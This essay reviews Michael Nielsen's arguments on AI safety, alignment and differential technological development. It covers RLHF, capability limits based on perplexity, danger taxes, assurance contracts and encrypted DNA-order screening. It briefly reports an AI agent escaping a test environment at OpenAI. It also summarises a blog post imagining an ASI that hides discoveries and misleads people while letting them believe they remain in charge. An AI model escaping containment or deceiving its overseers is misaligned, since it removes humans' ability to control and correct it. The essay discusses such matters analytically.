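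In 2016 Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter, and it quickly learned from users to repeat racial slurs and deny the Holocaust. Everyone could see the harm and knew that Microsoft's product had caused it. Nielsen thinks this failure helped push OpenAI and Anthropic to develop better training methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Anthropic's Constitutional AI trains a model to follow a set of written principles.

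Nielsen counts these methods, and nearly all the technical alignment work at the leading companies, as safety that markets supply. They make a system do what customers want and more acceptable to journalists and governments. The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* similarly argues that OpenAI and Anthropic are building "products that need to sell", and questions whether methods developed under that pressure are suited to preventing catastrophe.

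The danger that worries Nielsen most scores poorly on the checklist. A model that understands viruses well enough to design a gene therapy may also help someone design a pandemic. The danger can stay hidden in the model for years, and most of the victims would not be customers. It would also be hard to make the developer pay if the attacker had used another company's model built with the same know-how. Nielsen compares aligning a single system to making matches "safe". Societies control fire mainly by changing the world around the match, with building materials, alarms and fire codes. He cites an estimate that the United States spent $273 billion on such defences in 2014, when fires caused $55 billion of losses. No AI company has a commercial reason to pay for equivalent defences.

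### Does alignment work speed up the danger?

In his April 2025 talk, Nielsen goes further and argues that alignment work can make matters worse. RLHF made ChatGPT polite enough for the public, ChatGPT became one of the most rapidly adopted consumer products in history, and its success helped start a race to ASI that investors have funded heavily. Better alignment will also make later systems easier to sell, which will bring forward their dangerous capabilities. He believes that many people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction, or something similarly bad, more likely, though he says he has never hoped so desperately to be wrong.

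Paul Christiano, who developed RLHF, had already answered a version of this charge in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023), where he defended his work on the method at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. He thought researchers needed a basic solution before they could make progress on harder alignment problems. He also thought RLHF mattered little to companies' profits at the time, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that other people would have developed it as its commercial value grew. His "wild" guess was that he had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over the period, which might bring powerful AI forward by a few days. He warned that holding such methods back could lead people to underestimate AI and then catch up more abruptly.

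One commenter on the post guessed instead that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of investment, and attributed most of that effect to RLHF. Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could easily use. He said the comparisons he had seen between two earlier OpenAI models, one trained with RLHF and one without, showed a real but modest difference.

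That comparison is better evidence than either guess, but it bears on a narrower question than Nielsen's. Training a model on examples of good conversation is also a way to make it do what users want. If it could have replaced RLHF, ChatGPT did not need RLHF specifically, but it may still have needed some kind of practical alignment. I think Nielsen is probably right that a chatbot that behaved like Tay would not have attracted the same customers or money. Nobody knows how much sooner the extra customers and money will bring dangerous systems, and he gives no figure.

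Nielsen's advice to researchers also weakens his accusation against them. He says that one more person working on safety the market will supply anyway almost never does much good, since companies will always find somebody to do it. But if a company would have hired someone equally good, the person who took the job has hardly sped anything up either. The accusation is stronger against pioneers who developed a method years before the market would have, though their work also brought forward the safety benefits along with the danger.

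### The replies to Nielsen's talk

Several readers accepted part of the argument but still wanted more alignment work. On the Effective Altruism Forum, the commenter Sharmake told Nielsen that alignment was no longer the top priority but still did more good than harm. Chris Leong objected that other defences only buy time, whereas an aligned ASI could provide a stable long-term solution. Matrice Jacobine answered that such an ASI would have to dissolve existing human institutions, which would resist.

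A reader of Nielsen's talk on the forum LessWrong suggested aligning AI with a principle such as not developing technologies that human institutions cannot keep up with. The reader argued that an ASI should be able to foresee such dangers, since people often have. Physicists, for example, thought of a nuclear chain reaction before anyone had discovered fission. This is a good answer to the claim that an aligned system must hand over whatever it discovers. But it works only if all the powerful systems follow the principle, and Nielsen expects armies and others to build some that don't.

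Interfluidity's *Alignment is confinement* (2025), a blog post about the talk, imagines life under such a principle. An ASI trying to prevent mass death might hide dangerous discoveries from people, mislead them so that they were less likely to make those discoveries themselves, and let them believe they were still in charge. People would be safe but would live as something like pets, which would fail the half of Nielsen's goal that requires a society to keep its liberal values. The post also asks whose values the system would follow, since human groups want incompatible things.

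### Safety that costs a company money

Nielsen expects companies to support safety work that helps them grow and, in the long run, to suppress work that doesn't. Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview is some evidence against this, because the company put off selling the model to everyone else. But the restriction may also have been good business, since it may have protected Anthropic's reputation and spared it the blame for attacks. Nielsen's example of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, also fits his view poorly. He suggests that Musk may have given it looser safeguards because he was willing to lose customers in order to change social norms, but an owner could also accept losing customers in order to tighten safeguards.

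A better test would be a safety measure that reduces sales, that customers and journalists never notice, and that a company keeps even though its competitors go without. Some alignment research could lead to measures like this. Christiano wants more work on cases where a model gives wrong answers that people cannot recognise as wrong, where it seems to have information that it doesn't report, or where failures are rare but disastrous. Customers punish a company when its chatbot insults them, but they can't do so for errors they never discover. Part of technical alignment is therefore non-market safety by Nielsen's checklist. His advice allows for this, since he says only that working on non-market safety "mostly doesn't mean alignment", but a funder who took it as a reason to avoid the whole field would miss that part.

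## Choosing the means to favour protective technology

A society that wants safety its companies won't supply can slow the dangerous technology, tax it, pool money for protective work, or watch for misuse.

### Bans that leak

Nielsen thinks Bostrom was too quick to dismiss bans that nobody can enforce perfectly. He compares such bans to the locks on his own house, which won't stop a determined burglar but still leave him better off.

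The formula for exposed years supports him up to a point. If a ban stops four-fifths of attempts, a yearly risk of 5% falls to 1%, and the chance of getting through twenty exposed years rises from 37% to 82%. So an imperfect ban can be worth having even when one breach would be terminal, provided a defence is coming. If no defence ever comes, the ban only delays disaster, and the chance of getting through 200 years at 1% is 14%.

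Nielsen's example of a ban that partly worked is the nuclear technology that public opposition made too expensive to develop, without any legislature having to forbid it. He argues that commercial potential depends partly on public sentiment, so a society can change it. This is his reply to the objection that designs this expensive never had much commercial potential. But public opposition is hard to target, because protesters who make all reactors expensive also hold back the safer ones.

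Governments can also control something that a technology needs. The Dutch company ASML has a near-monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing circuits onto chips. In 2018, the United States pressed it to restrict sales to China, and similar restrictions were still in place in 2024. Nielsen guesses that a competitor might need well over a decade to catch up. But people in the industry gave him different explanations for ASML's lead, so governments probably can't create such a chokepoint at will.

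ASML is also a poor counterexample to Bostrom, who had already made an exception for technologies that need rare materials or large factories. An engineered virus needs neither, and AI is in between, because training a leading model takes a great many chips but small teams soon catch up. Nielsen attributes this more to openly shared know-how than to published models, and know-how is harder to stop at a border than a machine is.

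### Agreed limits on AI capabilities

An AI company that slows down alone may lose business to a less careful one. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI acted alone in September, when it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a test environment. It says the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

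Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal leaves out where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey it, and what would happen to a company that didn't.

It does suggest a yardstick. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had argued a few days earlier for using perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. If $p_i$ is the probability that a model gives to the word that actually comes next at position $i$ of a test text with $N$ words, then

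$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. If the probability rises to one in four, its perplexity falls to 4. Better models have lower perplexity, so a capability limit would be a minimum perplexity that companies promise not to go below until they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

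Mowshowitz (*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026) calls perplexity a good candidate for such a measure. He quotes a commenter from METR, a group that tests AI models, who isn't sure perplexity is the right measure but prefers it to a limit on computing power. Much recent progress seems to come from getting more out of the same chips, which a limit on computing power would not restrict.

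Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on shared measures, but saw problems with basing a limit on perplexity. Companies measure perplexity after the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. This leaves out the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model learns to solve scientific problems and write code. Kaplan argues that perplexity therefore misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

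That last effect could defeat the limit's purpose. A company that had reached the floor could keep improving its models by the route that nobody was measuring, so the limit would redirect dangerous work without slowing it much. The measure's relation to the real danger is also uncertain. In 2024 Nielsen described a link between perplexity and human-level AI as tantalising, but speculative and poorly understood.

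Someone would also have to do the checking. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes the company's plan to give evaluators from several outside organisations about as much access as its internal risk teams have. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor figures such as the share of the company's AI research done by AI. This would fill one gap in OpenAI's proposal, but only if competitors let in evaluators too, because a company has little reason to hold back if it alone is inspected.

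Competition law is another obstacle, since it exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. In September 2026 the Associated Press reported, in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, that chatbot subscribers had sued the four companies, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Pachocki's version may be easier to defend in court because each company would adopt the limits individually, but any company could then drop them too. A legal limit would deal with both problems, though only in the countries that passed it.

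### Taxing danger

A Pigouvian tax is set to equal the harm an activity does to third parties. It is meant for cases where the victims can't make a company pay. The company pays the government instead, so it has the same reason to reduce the harm as if the victims were its customers. Nobody has to decide in advance which technology should replace the harmful one.

Somebody has to put a price on the harm, and the example of carbon dioxide shows how hard that is. US officials estimate a "social cost of carbon", the damage done by emitting one more tonne. Nielsen gives rough figures of $50 under Barack Obama, less than $10 under Donald Trump and over $200 under Joe Biden. Burning a gallon of petrol releases about 8.9 kilograms of carbon dioxide, so a tax at these rates would add 44 cents, less than 9 cents, or more than $1.78 to the price of a gallon. Officials disagreed about how much weight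 to give to future harm and whether to count harm outside the United States. Nielsen finds the fourfold gap between the two Democratic presidents more striking than the gap between the parties.

Nielsen first floated an "AI danger tax" in December 2023, and a year later he explained why it would be much harder to set than a carbon tax. Anyone can measure a tonne of carbon, and every tonne does the same damage. But a model that looks safe may contain dangerous capabilities nobody has noticed, much as the physics of the early twentieth century looked harmless before it led to nuclear weapons. For a model that might help someone cause a trillion dollars of damage, the right tax is $1 million if the chance is one in a million and $100 million if it is one in ten thousand, and nobody knows how to tell these two cases apart. Nielsen says the tax on a system that could wipe out humanity would be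 essentially unbounded, which would amount to banning it.

A tax also raises problems of fairness, because most people use AI for harmless or useful things and would pay for damage done by a few. In his 2023 notes, Nielsen suggests that a company should also pay for harm done with the open-source models it releases, but he expects some harmful models to come from anonymous groups with almost no money to tax. Open-source models can also benefit people who never paid for them, which is an argument for a subsidy.

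Nielsen still thinks the idea is worth pursuing in narrow forms, such as a tax on security vulnerabilities or misinformation. The vulnerability tax looks more practical because investigators can count the flaws attackers exploited and estimate the losses, whereas a misinformation tax would require officials to decide what is false. Neither would put a price on the catastrophic risks that worry him most, but people would learn something about how such taxes work.

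### Fuel prices and car patents

Even a tax set at exactly the right level would do little for DTD if companies paid it and kept inventing the same things. In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (2016), Philippe Aghion and colleagues tested whether this happens in the car industry. They sorted patents from 80 countries into "dirty" ones, for internal combustion engines, and "clean" ones, for electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles.

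Changes in world oil prices affect all carmakers, so a simple before-and-after comparison would prove little, and the researchers calculated a separate fuel price for each firm. They averaged fuel prices, including tax, across countries, giving more weight to those where the firm had patented heavily before the study period. A firm that depended on a country with rising fuel taxes therefore faced a larger increase than one that did most of its business elsewhere, and the researchers could compare what the two invented.

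A 10% higher fuel price was associated with roughly 10% more clean patents and 6% fewer dirty ones. An industry that would otherwise produce 100 clean patents and 300 dirty ones would instead produce about 110 and 282, raising the clean share from 25% to 28%. So prices redirect invention, but a modest price change leaves most inventors doing what they did before. In the same study, firms with a history of dirty patents tended to keep producing them. This inertia is a reason to start early, before companies have built up expertise in the dangerous version of a technology.

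This is good evidence for Nielsen's hope that a society can get more protective technology by changing which technologies are profitable, but it doesn't carry over easily to AI. Drivers saw the price of fuel and wanted cars that used less, and carmakers already knew what the cleaner alternatives were. A danger tax on AI would need a quantity to charge for, comparable to fuel, and a safer product for customers to switch to.

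### Paying people to pledge

When many people each bear a small part of a danger, each may hope that the others will pay to reduce it. Nielsen's list of remedies includes dominant assurance contracts, which the economist Alexander Tabarrok devised to overcome this problem.

Suppose ten people would each gain $30 from a project. An organiser asks each of them to pledge $20 and promises to go ahead only if all ten agree. If anyone declines, the organiser returns the pledges and pays each person who pledged an extra $5. Each person then faces these outcomes:

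| | The other nine all pledge | At least one other declines |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge | gain $10 | gain $5 |
| Decline | gain nothing | gain nothing |

Pledging pays better whatever the others do, so all ten should pledge. The organiser then collects $200 and doesn't have to pay the bonus. Without the bonus, people who expected the project to fail would gain nothing by pledging, and enough of them might stay out to make it fail.

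The contract works because every pledge is essential. If the project could go ahead with only nine pledges, someone who expected the other nine people to pledge would gain $30 by declining and only $10 by pledging, so they would again be tempted to let the others pay. But a large group will almost never agree unanimously. If each person has a 1% chance of refusing, perhaps because they value the project at less than $20, ten people will all agree about 90% of the time. A thousand people will all agree about once in 23,000 tries, and after a typical failure the organiser would owe nearly $5,000 in bonuses.

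Many of the people who would benefit from preventing a global catastrophe aren't alive yet and can't pledge anything. Those who are alive disagree about how likely it is, so they can't say what prevention is worth to them. People who paid to prevent a pandemic might also never know whether their money had made a difference, whereas ten neighbours can see whether somebody has built the streetlight they paid for. The contracts look more useful for definite projects with a few large backers, such as a group of foundations or companies that all depend on the same piece of software.

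### Screening DNA orders in secret

Taxes and contracts rely on people responding to incentives, which a doomsday cult may not do. In a 2019 paper, Bostrom considers monitoring everyone to prevent attacks by such groups, with citizens wearing "freedom tags" watched by "freedom officers". Nielsen recoils from this, but he asks whether people could design surveillance that prevents catastrophe while protecting liberty at least as well as today's societies do. He calls this provably beneficial surveillance, and by "provably" he means very strong safeguards, including mathematical proofs where possible.

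His most developed example is DNA synthesis. A customer can send a company a sequence of DNA letters and get the molecule back by post. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, who do about 80% of this work, voluntarily check customers' identities and compare orders with a database of dangerous pathogens. If an order looks too similar to one of these pathogens and the customer doesn't have permission, they refuse it and report it to the police.

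Nielsen says the scheme is easy to evade, because the software looks for close relatives of known pathogens. The scheme also gives the companies power over their customers. The companies keep records of every order for at least eight years and are not obliged to encrypt them, so an employee or a hacker could learn what a competitor is working on. The pathogen list is itself dangerous, since an attacker could use it for ideas.

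Nielsen describes three cryptographic remedies, some of which a collaboration called SecureDNA has built into a prototype:

1. The synthesis company encrypts the order before sending it for screening, so that the screening service never learns what the customer wants to make. The synthesis company itself still has to know the sequence.
2. The company keeps an encrypted record that it can't routinely read. If a new pathogen later appears, investigators can check whether it matches any past order, and an outside authority can then supply a key, much as a court issues a search warrant, to identify the customer.
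3. The list of dangerous sequences is encrypted too, and trusted experts can add to it without revealing what they have added.

This is a real improvement on keeping a file of customers' secrets, but it shifts power as well as limiting it. Whoever holds the key can open the records, and Nielsen wrote in 2026 that relying on trusted authorities creates a single point of failure. One remedy would be to split the key so that using it required the agreement of, for example, any three of five independent bodies. The secret list is a harder problem, because outsiders who can't read it also can't tell whether somebody has added a harmless sequence to block a rival's research.

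People who know enough to guard against a danger can also cause it. In 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. The FBI concluded in 2008 that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an army biodefence researcher who had helped with the investigation. Encryption would not have stopped a trusted expert with legitimate access to the bacteria.

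DNA screening is also easier than most other monitoring would be, because orders pass through a fairly small number of companies and arrive as text that a computer can check. Someone who asks for help from an AI model running on a private computer leaves no such record. Nielsen calls provably beneficial surveillance an idea of last resort and says nobody yet knows how to achieve it. He keeps working on it because he expects surveillance to grow after each crisis anyway, usually in a form the police choose.

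### Nielsen's seven suggestions

Near the end of the DTD essay, Nielsen lists seven things people could work on now:

1. Self-sustaining colonies in space, which would be out of reach of some disasters on Earth.
2. A venture capital fund for DTD.
3. An "AI Safety Watch", a blog and database of AI incidents modelled on Retraction Watch, which tracks withdrawn scientific papers.
4. Ways to create new research fields faster, since the study of extreme risks has struggled to become established.
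5. Brain-computer interfaces whose early design choices make them safer.
6. Mechanisms for paying for public goods, including assurance contracts.
7. Companies that use ASI for protective work.

One reader who recommended the essay online was a bit sceptical of this list, but gave no reasons. The list is uneven. Space colonies could take centuries, as Nielsen more or less admits, and he lists brain-computer interfaces among the technologies that people can't agree are protective. Most items on the list also give more power to the people who build technology. Nielsen worries that DTD does this in general, because it treats more technology as the solution to the problems technology causes.

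Investors have taken up the second suggestion. The start-up investor Entrepreneur First began a programme for founders of defensive technology companies in 2024, and Geoff Ralston, a former president of Y Combinator, launched the Safe AI Fund in 2025. But venture capitalists need their companies to make money, so they will mostly fund safety that somebody already wants to buy. In Nielsen's more interesting version, Pigouvian taxes would supply some of the money, as carbon taxes might pay for removing carbon from the air. A fund with tax money, which neither of these investors has, could support work with no customers.

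The incident monitor partly existed before he suggested it. The AI Incident Database has collected reports since 2020, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, began tracking incidents in the news in 2023. Neither can easily cover incidents inside a company that never reach the news. The public knows about the agent that escaped at OpenAI because OpenAI disclosed it. Anthropic's plan for outside evaluators who report incidents could therefore add more than another database would, if the evaluators are free to publish what they find.

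Using advanced AI for protection has progressed furthest, most visibly in Anthropic's project to give defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview. In biology, Nielsen's friend Hannu Rajaniemi runs Red Queen Bio, a company that uses AI to develop defences against biological threats. OpenAI led a $15 million investment in it in 2025. This is slight evidence against Nielsen's view that AI developers have no reason to pay for defences outside their own models, though the sum is tiny compared with what they spend on making AI more capable.

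In the DTD essay, Nielsen said he was coming to think that using ASI for DTD might be "absolutely essential", and he found this unsettling. Somebody would first have to build the ASI, and he thinks the companies trying to build it are making the danger worse. By December 2024 he had decided that people shouldn't work for these companies unless the companies were making major sacrifices for non-market safety, and he doubted that any of the leading ones were. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 is the kind of sacrifice he was asking for. But it came after an escape, and OpenAI's call for shared rules is partly an admission that a company can't pause often on its own.
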